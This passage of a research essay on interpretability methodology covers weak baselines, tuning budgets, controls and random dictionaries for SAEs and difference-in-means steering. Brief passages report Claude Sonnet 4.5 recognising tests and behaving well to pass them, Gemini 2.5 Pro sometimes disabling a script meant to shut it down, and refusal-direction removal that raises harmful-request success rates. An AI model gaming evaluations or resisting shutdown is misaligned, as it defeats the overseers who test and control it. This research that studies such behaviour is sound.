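Difference-in-means does appear as a rival to the intervention. Arditi and colleagues had earlier used it to find a direction for refusing harmful requests, and then removed this direction from the model's weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

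| Model | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | "Safety" heads changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 8.2 | 73.0 | 84.3 |

The 72.7-point gain in the abstract is the average improvement over the unmodified models. The average advantage over removing the refusal direction is 19.5 points, and most of it comes from Llama-2. Su and colleagues tuned s for each model but took the refusal-direction figures for Llama-2 and Qwen from the earlier paper. The two interventions also differ in more than the choice of heads, so the table can't show whether SAMD chooses heads better than a simpler ranking.

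Su and colleagues say that no comparable work exists because, to their knowledge, they are the first to combine head attribution with intervention for arbitrary concepts. Even if the combination is new, researchers can still compare each part with something older. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a later paper, shows that one such comparison is practical. It also selects groups of attention heads, and it compares the effect of removing them with the effect of removing matched random heads.

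### When leaving out a baseline is reasonable

A paper can reasonably leave out difference-in-means if it studies a question that difference-in-means can't answer and limits its claims to that question. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as tools for discovery on these grounds, since nobody can build a contrast set for a concept they haven't thought of. Such a paper still needs a baseline, such as a topic model. The argument doesn't apply to SAMD, which starts from a named concept.

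A similar argument is that the new method needs no labels. This justifies leaving out a simple baseline only if the method uses no labels at any step and labels are hard to get. SAEs often fail the first condition, because a researcher may still need labels to choose the right feature, as in AxBench. SAMD needs a set of positive examples, and a researcher could usually use ordinary text as the negatives for a baseline.

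The second condition often fails too, because a language model can easily write examples of most concepts. Labels can still be scarce, such as when a concept requires a doctor's diagnosis or when a model has shown some behaviour only a few times. Even then, a comparison on a few concepts with labels would show how much accuracy readers give up by not labelling.

Until recently, researchers also lacked a shared benchmark. Wu and colleagues write that earlier benchmarks for steering covered only a few methods at a very small scale. Some had a limited set of tasks, and one made the model continue from a fixed opening. Without a shared benchmark, researchers have to reimplement each method they want to compare against. This can take weeks for a complicated method, and mistakes in the implementation make the comparison misleading. That is a fair reason to leave out a complicated method, but it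 doesn't justify leaving out a baseline that takes a few lines of code.

This excuse has become weaker since AxBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark appeared in 2025. Researchers who score attention heads can now also compare their methods with those in *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al.) and *Head pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025). But a paper that runs only a benchmark's standard baselines will miss any that the benchmark left out, so the omission can become permanent.

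### Reasons that explain an omission but don't justify it

Researchers can compare a new method with a baseline even though nobody knows the true location of a concept in a large model. Wu and colleagues write that evaluating SAEs remains an open problem because there is no true set of features to compare them with. But showing that a new method works already requires some score, and researchers can compute that score for a baseline too. For example, Su and colleagues measured how often a model answered in French after they changed five heads, and they could have measured this for any other five.

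The choice of test matters more when there is no ground truth. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested claims about the roles of attention heads and found that some common kinds of evidence for a role can be present without others. For example, a head can be necessary for an answer, and its output can repair the answer within the same prompt but not have the same effect in another prompt. A baseline could therefore win on one test and lose on another, which is a reason to run several.

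Some researchers may leave out a difference in means because they think it is too trivial to publish. But readers can't always predict how a simple baseline will score. The word counter in AxBench and the ranking of heads by activation size, for example, did surprisingly well.

Researchers' taste is probably another reason. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, that researchers in the field, including the team itself, have a strong bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques.

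Authors may also prefer not to compare a new method with a simple baseline if they expect a tie, because a tie makes the method look less novel. This doesn't justify leaving the comparison out, since readers would want to know about a likely tie. A paper can still be worthwhile after a tie, because the new method may have other advantages, such as needing less compute, as Matryoshka Attribution does.

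Some omissions are probably oversights. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examines papers written by AI agents and finds that many compare their methods mainly with older or easier baselines. One paper's data-cleaning method is very similar to an existing method called ShapleyPipe, but the paper neither cites ShapleyPipe nor compares against it. Career incentives can't be the whole explanation, since agents don't have careers, though they may have picked up the habit from papers by people.

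### Weak baselines in other fields

Researchers have measured the problem more carefully in other areas of machine learning, such as recommender systems, which predict what films or products someone will like. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) re-examined neural methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They reproduced 12 and found that simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, could outperform 11 of them. None of the computationally complex methods was consistently better than older learning methods.

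McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid mechanics and similar problems. These papers usually aim to get a solution faster than a standard numerical solver. Of the 82 papers they found that made this comparison, 76 claimed that machine learning did better.

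McGreivy and Hakim judged these 76 papers by two rules. First, the comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal runtime, because a standard solver can also run faster by giving up some accuracy. Second, the standard solver had to be efficient for that equation. By these rules, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one, and two were doubtful. When they were unsure whether a paper had followed a rule, they generally gave the paper the benefit of the doubt.

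They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. In nine, the stronger solver was at least a hundred times faster than the weaker one, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. They mainly chose highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so the 70% rate may not hold across all the papers.

Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements, just as Matryoshka Attribution had a smaller lead over better-tuned integrated gradients. McGreivy and Hakim also marked down three papers that used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix. Su and colleagues similarly put the 72.7-point gain over unmodified models in their abstract but left the comparison with the refusal direction for the results.

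Both reviews show that researchers can overrate complex methods for years despite peer review, even when good simple methods are well known. But the 79% figure is not an estimate for interpretability. Speed at equal accuracy is a clear measure of success for a solver, whereas interpretability researchers disagree about what to measure. Numerical solvers have also been developed for decades, so they are much harder to beat than a difference between two averages. The physics papers also included a baseline, though often a weak one, while Su and colleagues did not compare their ranking of heads with any baseline.

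The causes probably apply to interpretability better than the numbers do. McGreivy and Hakim largely blame researchers' freedom in designing comparisons and a bias towards positive results. Interpretability researchers have at least as much freedom, because they also choose the concepts, the layers and often the measure of success.

### Starting with the simplest method

Google DeepMind's team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only when these fail.

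The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so it was a difference in means with one example on each side. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. It is hard to rule out that some of the misbehaviour was a side effect of the steering, as the DeepMind team also points out.

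In the team's own example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

The team picked these examples to illustrate its view, so they don't show how often simple methods are enough. The advice doesn't depend on how often they are, because trying them takes a few days, and if they fail, the researcher knows what a new method has to do better. The team regrets not working this way with SAEs in 2024, when it measured progress mostly by how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed activations. It says it learned far more from testing SAEs on concrete tasks.

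According to the same post, baselines are crucial for papers that contribute a method. A paper that contributes an understanding of some model doesn't have to beat a baseline, and can instead derive a prediction that isn't obvious and test it. By this standard, Su and colleagues needed baselines because their main contribution is a method. The study that found a model planning its rhymes didn't need to outperform anything, but it did need the interventions that tested its explanation.

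Lindsey's team follows its curiosity until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way. Google DeepMind's team considers this approach unusually successful but doesn't expect it to suit most researchers. It suggests exploring for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can confirm the findings.

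Critics of the post think that even this gives too much weight to measurable results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with methods that ignore the model's internals. Researchers then continue the work that wins this competition, which may not produce the most understanding.

Prompting steered best in AxBench, but it doesn't show how a model represents a concept, which is a good argument against using it as the only standard. The argument is weaker against difference-in-means, which uses activations and takes almost no compute.

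Another objection is that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and nobody can predict which ones will be useful. Google DeepMind's team concedes this might be true and wants part of the field to work that way, but thinks too many researchers already do. A promising method can also lose to simple baselines at first and improve later. Researchers can still publish such a method early if they present it as an idea to develop and don't claim it finds concepts better than existing methods.

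## Giving each method the same question, labels and tuning

A new method can beat difference-in-means without being any better at locating the concept. This can happen if the test suits the new method better, if it used more labelled data, if its developers tried more settings, or if it changed the activations by a larger amount.

### Deciding what to estimate

In the earlier example of two neurons with shared noise, the linear discriminant was the better detector, but only the difference in means correctly showed that neuron 2 didn't encode the concept. Which of them steers better depends on how the later layers read the concept. A researcher therefore has to choose the question before the metric:

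| Question | Quantity to estimate | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | How well a score separates texts with the concept from texts without it | AUROC on new texts |
| Encoding | How the activation changes when only the concept changes | Cosine with the change in new matched pairs |
| Use | How the output changes when someone edits the activation | Ablation or steering on new prompts |

AUROC measures how well a method detects a concept, so a higher AUROC doesn't by itself show that the method finds the model's representation of that concept more accurately.

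Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. They ask researchers to specify the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. They also ask for the intervention class, which is the set of edits the claim covers, such as adding a vector at one layer, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

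The equivalence class matters for steering. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first number in an activation. Then adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) have the same effect on the output, so no steering test can show which vector is the concept's direction. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that successful steering for refusal or politeness shows that a vector can control the behaviour, but that the vector may mix several concepts or work by a route the model doesn't normally use. They would want further evidence, such as the vector having the same effect on other kinds of text.

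They sort questions with a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with refusal. On the first step, a researcher finds that activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses a request. This supports the claim that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. On the second, the researcher changes the activations and the refusal rate changes. This supports the claim that the change affects refusal on the tested prompts, but not on new jailbreaks. On the third, the researcher asks what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

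Joshi and colleagues consider answers to this last kind of question largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for some of them, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with any edit, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial. It is still hard to find an edit that changes only the concept.

A question on the second step is usually enough for comparing methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a typical one, the average effect of setting one variable to a given value on some outcome. For French, this could be the average change in the share of French answers, over a stated set of prompts, when a researcher fixes five attention heads at their mean output. This allows a fair comparison between two methods that are each used to select five heads.

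One could object that none of this matters if a method works on a useful task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success on others only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the first test and fail the next. Both points have merit, because researchers don't need a causal theory to report that method A scored higher on a test, but they do need one to claim that it finds the concept more accurately.

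In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half the claims to be stronger than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues judged a claim's strength mainly from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording more than false findings. Lin and Liu (2026) looked at ten papers in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. A second audit, with a sample of 30 and two human coders, had similar results, although some exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu suggest that authors list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

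### Counting labels, text and pretrained models

Even when two methods answer the same question, they may start from very different information. The detection test in AxBench is a good example:

| Method | Labelled examples per concept | Other models needed beforehand | Calls to another language model per new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 144 | A language model to write the positives | 0 |
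| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0 | An SAE and a language model to describe its features | 0 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 144 | An SAE and a language model to write the positives | 0 |
| Prompting | 0 | None | 1 |

In practice, difference-in-means needed only a description of the concept and a language model to write the positive examples, even though the method uses labels.

If only one method has labels, the gap between the scores reflects both the labels and the quality of the method. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations with known features. On the 4,096 most common features, logistic regression reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The regression had the true labels for two million activations, while the SAE learned its features without any, so part of the gap comes from the labels, although the paper attributes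 the gap to a limitation of current SAE designs. With 20 labels per feature, the regression might well have scored lower than the SAE.

One remedy is to use the labels to choose the SAE's feature, as in the third row of the table. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses 600 labelled texts to pick one SAE feature for each class and to decide whether high or low values indicate the class. It does the same with the raw coordinates from which the SAE computes its features, then tests both choices on another 1,200 texts. The raw coordinates had the higher AUROC in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18.

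The 18 wins are weaker evidence than they seem, because the paper compared each of nine raw scores twice, with SAEs at two levels of sparsity. The number of candidates also differed, since each SAE had 1,024 features while the number of raw coordinates depended on how many dimensions the researchers had kept. A larger pool has more good candidates and more that score well by chance. Testing on new texts corrects for the chance results, but the larger pool still has the advantage of more good candidates.

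A probe can benefit more from labels than a single SAE feature can, because the probe can adjust thousands of weights. The result of comparing the two therefore depends partly on how many weights each can use. Comparing one feature with one neuron, or 16 features with 16 neurons, removes that difference.

The other remedy is to plot performance against the number of labels. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains the same kind of classifier on several text representations, using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 labelled documents per class. Every method gets the same documents, and the paper repeats the test with five random draws. It summarises each curve by its average height, with the number of labels on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling counts equally.

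Average accuracy across different numbers of labels can hide which method is better at a particular number. Suppose method A has an accuracy of 0.80 with any number of labels, while method B starts at 0.55 with one label per class and gains 0.05 with every doubling, reaching 0.95 with 256. A has the higher average (0.80 against 0.75), but B is better with more than 32 labels per class. An SAE with a well-chosen feature could plausibly behave like A, and a probe like B. A paper that tests only one number of labels could therefore find either method better, depending on the number it chose.

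Wu and colleagues plotted the scores of their own method, ReFT-r1, against the number of examples, from 6 to 144, on ten concepts. The scores levelled off before 144, so ReFT-r1 may not need that many. They didn't do this for difference-in-means, so it is unclear which method would be better with six examples.

Labels also count as supervision when a researcher uses them for something other than training, such as choosing features. Jørgensen and Hansen used tagged posts from entire forums to choose their SAE features, while the LoRA score in their comparison came from 72 generated positive examples per concept. Even if the concepts had been the same, the two methods would have had different amounts and kinds of information.

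### The best of a hundred settings

Suppose two methods are equally good, and none of their settings makes any real difference. A researcher tries 100 settings of the new method and one of the baseline, on validation data where each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method will look better by about 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05 by luck. With ten settings the gap would be about 0.03, and with a thousand about 0.065.

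Real settings usually share the same validation texts, so their errors are partly correlated and the false lead is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75, it falls by half, to 0.025. That is still large compared with many published improvements. The top three detectors in AxBench, for instance, differed by at most 0.004.

Scoring the chosen setting on held-out data removes this inflation, because the noise in the new score played no part in the choice. But if the settings truly differ in quality, the method that was searched keeps another advantage. Suppose the settings' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 100 then looks about 0.07 better than a typical setting, and about 0.035 of that lead remains on held-out data. The remaining lead is real, but it comes from the search, and the baseline might have gained as much from a search of its own. The remedy is to give both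 methods the same number of tries.

With 32 layers and three ways of pooling token scores, difference-in-means has 96 possible settings. Steering adds another setting to tune, its strength. Baselines for other tasks can be just as sensitive to their settings, as Arora and colleagues found when they retuned integrated gradients for their test of Matryoshka Attribution.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for every type of probe, which divided the search fairly. Two of their earlier choices were less even. They ran the main experiments on the layer where the ordinary probes did best, which could have put the SAE probes at a disadvantage. They also used average test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which could have favoured the SAEs. The choice of SAEs therefore can't explain why the SAE probes didn't help, but the choice of layer could have contributed.

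If researchers have already searched for a new method's best settings and repeating the search for the baseline is impractical, they can at least estimate what a smaller search would have found. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends reporting the expected best validation score for each number of tries. Suppose the new method scored 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 with three randomly chosen settings. The expected best score is 0.80 with one try and 0.867 with two, which is the average of the higher score over the three possible pairs. A baseline run with only one setting should therefore be compared with 0.80 rather than with the new method's best score of 0.90.

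The original formula draws settings with replacement, so it can pick the same one twice, which makes its figure for two tries slightly lower, at 0.844. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares estimators of this kind and warns against judging them by bias alone. All of them use validation scores, so they show how large the search was but don't remove the effect of luck on those scores.

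*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) offers some evidence on how many tuning trials are enough, though it comes from a different field, which trains programs to control robots and similar systems. It ran 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset, then checked what results a smaller search would have given. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25–50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stops tuning when the scores level off may therefore have good settings for every method and still pick the wrong one as best. The choice of settings also caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of cases, or 83% without outliers. Interpretability methods may need fewer trials, but repeating one setting with five seeds may not cover the main source of uncertainty.

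Choosing neurons is also a search, usually a much larger one than the search for settings. In their audit of 17 models, Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for single neurons that respond to one concept, such as Paris. They measured selectivity as d′, the difference between a neuron's mean activations with and without the concept, divided by the standard deviation of its activations. In one representative model, the best neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them, but only about 2 on new ones. If activations were normally distributed, AUROC would fall from almost exactly 1 to about 0.92. For several concepts, the chosen neuron did worse on new sentences than neurons chosen for meaningless pseudo-concepts.

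### A steering trend that depended on the settings

The same audit contains the clearest example of what can go wrong when the strength of an intervention varies. Wu, Zhao and Chen computed a difference in means for each concept, using neutral sentences as the negatives. They first added these vectors to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, multiplying them by the same number in each model. The effect on the probability of a target word rose steadily with model size, which made larger models seem easier to steer.

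But the same multiplier didn't mean the same intervention. The length of the vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the length of the activation it changed, so some models received more than twice the relative dose of others. To make the doses comparable, Wu, Zhao and Chen changed the activation h to

h′ = h + c‖h‖ × d/‖d‖

where d is the steering vector and c is the strength. If c is 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation in every model.

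They also made the test stricter. A concept passes only if its vector makes words for that concept more likely relative to a control concept, the control's vector does the opposite, and random vectors do neither. At first they applied every vector two-thirds of the way through the network with c = 1. Then they tried 15 combinations of layer and strength on three-quarters of the concepts, applied the best combination to the remaining quarter, and rotated the groups. These are the shares of concepts that passed:

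| Qwen3 model | Fixed layer and strength | Chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the fixed operating point, larger models could seem harder to steer, the opposite of the first result. When the researchers chose the operating point using other concepts, the pass rate was at least 0.71 in every model. The effect still grew by 0.31 with each doubling of model size, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to +0.73, so the growth wasn't statistically significant.

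The operating point is only part of the reason the columns differ. The right-hand column covers 24 concepts, while the left-hand one seems to cover only the eight from an earlier stage of the study, since all its values are multiples of one-eighth. With eight concepts, the drop from 0.50 to 0.25 amounts to two concepts. For all five models, the best of the three available layers was also the deepest, 80% of the way through the model, so the best layer overall may be deeper still.

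The interval also doesn't rule out a real trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to exclude growth of 0.3 per doubling. That estimate may be too low, because they calculated the interval by resampling concepts, which leaves out the differences between separately trained models. The average effects in the five models were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. In an ordinary straight-line fit to these averages, the slope's standard error is about 1.3, several times the slope itself.

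It is also unclear which correction made the trend disappear. Wu, Zhao and Chen write that correcting any one of the units, the operating point or the measure of the effect is enough. To separate the causes, they tested raw and calibrated units with fixed and held-out operating points, and found no significant trend in any of the four combinations. But all four used the improved measure of the effect, so they didn't test what happens when only the units change. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which only just includes zero. The relative dose also went up and down as model size increased, so it can't easily explain a steady rise by itself. The safest conclusion is that the first result wasn't robust, and that a fixed multiplier isn't a sound way to compare steerability across models.

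If one method's vector is three times as long as another's, using the same multiplier for both mostly tests the effect of length. Scaling all vectors to the same length doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because an equally long vector in another direction can have a much larger effect, as Wu, Zhao and Chen acknowledge. Fixing the length can also put a method at a disadvantage. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues fixed the vectors of their other supervised methods at length 1 but exempted the supervised steering vector, which they found hard to steer with under that constraint.

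The type of intervention also affects the score. Wu and colleagues tested two interventions on the same SAE features. Adding a feature's vector to the activation scored 0.165 on average, while fixing the feature at a chosen value scored 0.088. A comparison should therefore either use the same type of intervention for every method or use validation data to choose each method's intervention.

Giving each method the same number of strengths to try and choosing the best one on validation prompts is better than matching lengths. Showing the results at every strength also helps, since more steering tends to do more damage. Wu and colleagues plot how strongly the concept appears against how well the answer follows the instruction. ReFT-r1 has the strongest concept at any given level of instruction-following, so its lead doesn't depend on a lucky choice of strength.

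The audit's main test has no such quality check, because it measures the probabilities of chosen words, not whether the text makes sense. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for Paris produced a fluent story at strength c = 0.2, but at c = 0.35 the text kept repeating "Paris" and "France". The main search used strengths from 0.25 to 4. Other models and concepts may stay fluent at higher strengths, but some of the "best" operating points could well have produced unreadable text.

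### Reporting the cost

A small gain in accuracy may not be worth much more money or computing time, and readers can judge this only if a paper reports these along with accuracy. The $0.008 per concept that Wu and colleagues report covers only generating the training data. Jørgensen and Hansen report that their whole experiment, including the steering tests, ran within 24 hours on a single H100 node for most forums.

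The tests can easily take more compute than the method. To steer towards one concept in AxBench, a model wrote answers to ten instructions at each of 14 strengths. A judge then rated all 140 answers, which is about as many texts as the entire training set. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions and 20 strengths, or 400 answers for each pair of feature and label. Computing a difference in means takes almost no compute by comparison, so a paper that describes the method as needing little compute should state whether that includes finding the strength.

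When a comparison includes a pretrained dictionary such as an SAE, it makes sense to report the training cost and the cost per concept separately. Suppose that training an SAE costs $10,000 and finding a feature in it costs nothing, while data for a difference in means costs $0.008 per concept. The SAE would pay for itself after 1.25 million concepts. If a researcher needs the same labelled examples to choose the feature, the SAE saves nothing per concept and never pays for itself. Someone who downloads a free SAE doesn't pay the $10,000, but they would have to pay for training if they wanted to study a model for which nobody has trained one.

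Comparisons should also count labelling time. When experts have to provide the labels, a method that needs ten labels could be preferable to a slightly more accurate one that needs a thousand.

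## Controls, metrics and statistics for the comparison

Even when two methods get the same labels and the same amount of tuning, both can score well for reasons unrelated to the concept. Researchers check for this with controls, which are comparisons designed to be uninformative about the concept. If a control scores almost as well as the method, the score is poor evidence that the method found the concept.

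### What each control rules out

| Control | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random direction | Any edit of this size would change the output |
| Random order of components | The metric rewards keeping many components, whichever they are |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure gives the same result for two arbitrary groups |
| Made-up concept | A search through many neurons finds a match for anything |
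| Word counts | The text alone is enough to predict the labels |
| Untrained network | The result comes from the input or the architecture, not from training |

Two of these controls have already mattered in this comparison. A word counter reached an AUROC of 0.914 on AxBench, and a random order of components scores about 0.25 on CPR.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses several controls in its study of a stage of training at which a language model does worse than chance on a task with repeated names. The paper fits a direction for whether a name has appeared before and intervenes along it. The model's logit difference fell from −0.753 to −1.072 over successive steps of the intervention. The behaviour stayed roughly the same with five random directions, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and a random direction at right angles to the fitted one. The last control adds little, because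 a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is already almost at right angles to the fitted one. The shuffled-label direction is more informative, since it comes from the same fitting procedure and the same activations.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. A method that is no better than random has a 1/(n + 1) probability of beating all n random controls. With five random directions, this is about 0.17, which is weak evidence by itself. The same paper compares its selected attention heads with 200 sets of heads with similar features, which allows a probability as low as 0.005.

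### Control tasks and saliency checks

Two earlier papers made such controls common. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network's representation or the probe's own ability to memorise. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If "chat" has label 1 and "chien" has label 0, a probe that memorises words will do well even on new sentences, although the labels mean nothing. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.90 has a selectivity of 0.07, while one with 0.95 and 0.70 has 0.25, so they would trust the second more.

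Ordinary shuffling doesn't measure this, because no probe can beat guessing on new data if every occurrence of a word gets its own random label. Shuffling can still reveal leaks between training and test data, and it works well when every item appears only once. For example, Wu, Zhao and Chen used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from the activations for the cities' names. On cities they hadn't seen, the probes explained about 43–68% of the variance across all 17 models, but almost none when the coordinates were shuffled among the cities.

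The untrained-network control comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018). Saliency maps use gradients to highlight the important pixels of an image. The paper replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced very similar maps. Such a map can't explain how the trained network recognises birds, even if it outlines a bird convincingly.

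### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap et al. applied this check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features, then used each description to predict whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

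In the largest model, the AUROCs for trained and random networks overlapped. Another control replaced each token's initial vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and its AUROC was close to 0.5. At the smallest model sizes, the random networks did worse than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the same kind of score separates trained from random one-layer networks.

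One explanation is that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. An SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" in such a network, and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap et al. tested this idea by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. The SAEs therefore did find something different in trained models, but the description score didn't reflect the difference.

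Difference-in-means would probably have the same problem. An untrained network gives "le" and "the" different vectors, so French and English text have different average activations. For a concept that depends on vocabulary, a direction from an untrained network could have a high AUROC, and only the trained network's improvement over that AUROC would reflect what it learned.

### Random dictionaries

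Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline fixes the decoder's vectors at random values and trains the rest. Another fixes the encoder instead. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, can learn but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting vectors. These are results from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

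| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Fixed decoder | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of a probe on one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The first row is for one SAE design and the others are for another, and the rows use different levels of sparsity.)

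Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, because their baselines match trained SAEs. Their conclusion is convincing for the probing test, where even a fixed random decoder did as well as a trained one. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

The soft-frozen decoder, which produced most of the other close matches, is far from random because its constraint leaves enough freedom to learn a good deal about a concept. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

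The editing test also distinguishes trained SAEs from the fixed decoder more clearly than the raw scores suggest. A successful edit changes one fact and leaves others alone. For example, it makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The fixed decoder scores 0.07–0.12 above that baseline, and the trained SAE scores 0.22–0.24 above it.

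Other intervention tests also find a difference. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Makelov and colleagues found that a fixed random decoder was markedly worse than trained dictionaries at controlling how a model completes sentences in the indirect object identification task. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that a trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one in an ablation test, but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one. Most of the advantage over the untrained dictionary seems to come from training the encoder, which is also trained in the soft-frozen baseline.

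### Matching the control to the method

A random control is informative only if it matches the method in everything except the part being tested. In the erasure experiment by Razdan and Balamurugan, a new probe's AUROC fell sharply after LEACE removed one direction, but barely changed after a random direction was removed. The random edits matched LEACE in the number of directions removed, but not in how far they moved the activations.

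Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 3 along a concept direction and 0.5 along a typical random one. Removing the concept direction changes an activation by an average squared distance of 9, compared with 0.25 for the random direction. Making an equally large change would require removing 36 random directions instead of one. A researcher may therefore need two controls, one that removes the same number of directions as the concept edit and one that changes activations by the same amount.

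The mismatch probably matters little in this experiment, because a newly trained probe can adapt to a large change as long as the information is still there. It would matter much more if Razdan and Balamurugan had measured generated text, because the model's later layers stay fixed and can't adapt to an edit.

Their main experiment uses a more closely matched control. It tests an edit that replaces an activation h with

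m + β(I − C)(h − m)

where m is the average activation for a trait such as sycophancy, C is a matrix fitted to how those activations vary, and β is 2. If this edit changes the model's answers, the matrix might deserve the credit, but so might m or β. Razdan and Balamurugan therefore compared it with m + β(h − m), which drops only the matrix.

Each answer was scored from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. Across 12 combinations of model and trait, including the matrix changed the average score by between −4.75 and +5.25 points, and every 95% interval included zero. Comparing only with the unedited model couldn't have shown this. But some intervals extended to about 13 points, so the matrix may still have an effect. At the tested setting, the matrix also contributed only a small part of the edit.

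A control can match a method on some properties but differ on others that could affect the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match related entries across datasets. Its control is a random dictionary with the same number of features and almost the same average number active at once. The SAE scored 0.10–0.13 higher on biomedical tasks, on a scale where 1 means the right match always comes first. But the random dictionary had a median of only 50 active features, compared with a mean of more than 120, and 11% of its features were never active in the sample used to set it up. Some of the SAE's lead could come from this difference. A random dictionary with a separate threshold for each feature, as in the SAE, would be a better control.

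### Choosing a metric

Methods can rank differently on detection, ablation and steering, as the linear probe's results in AxBench showed, so averaging the scores would hide what each method is good for.

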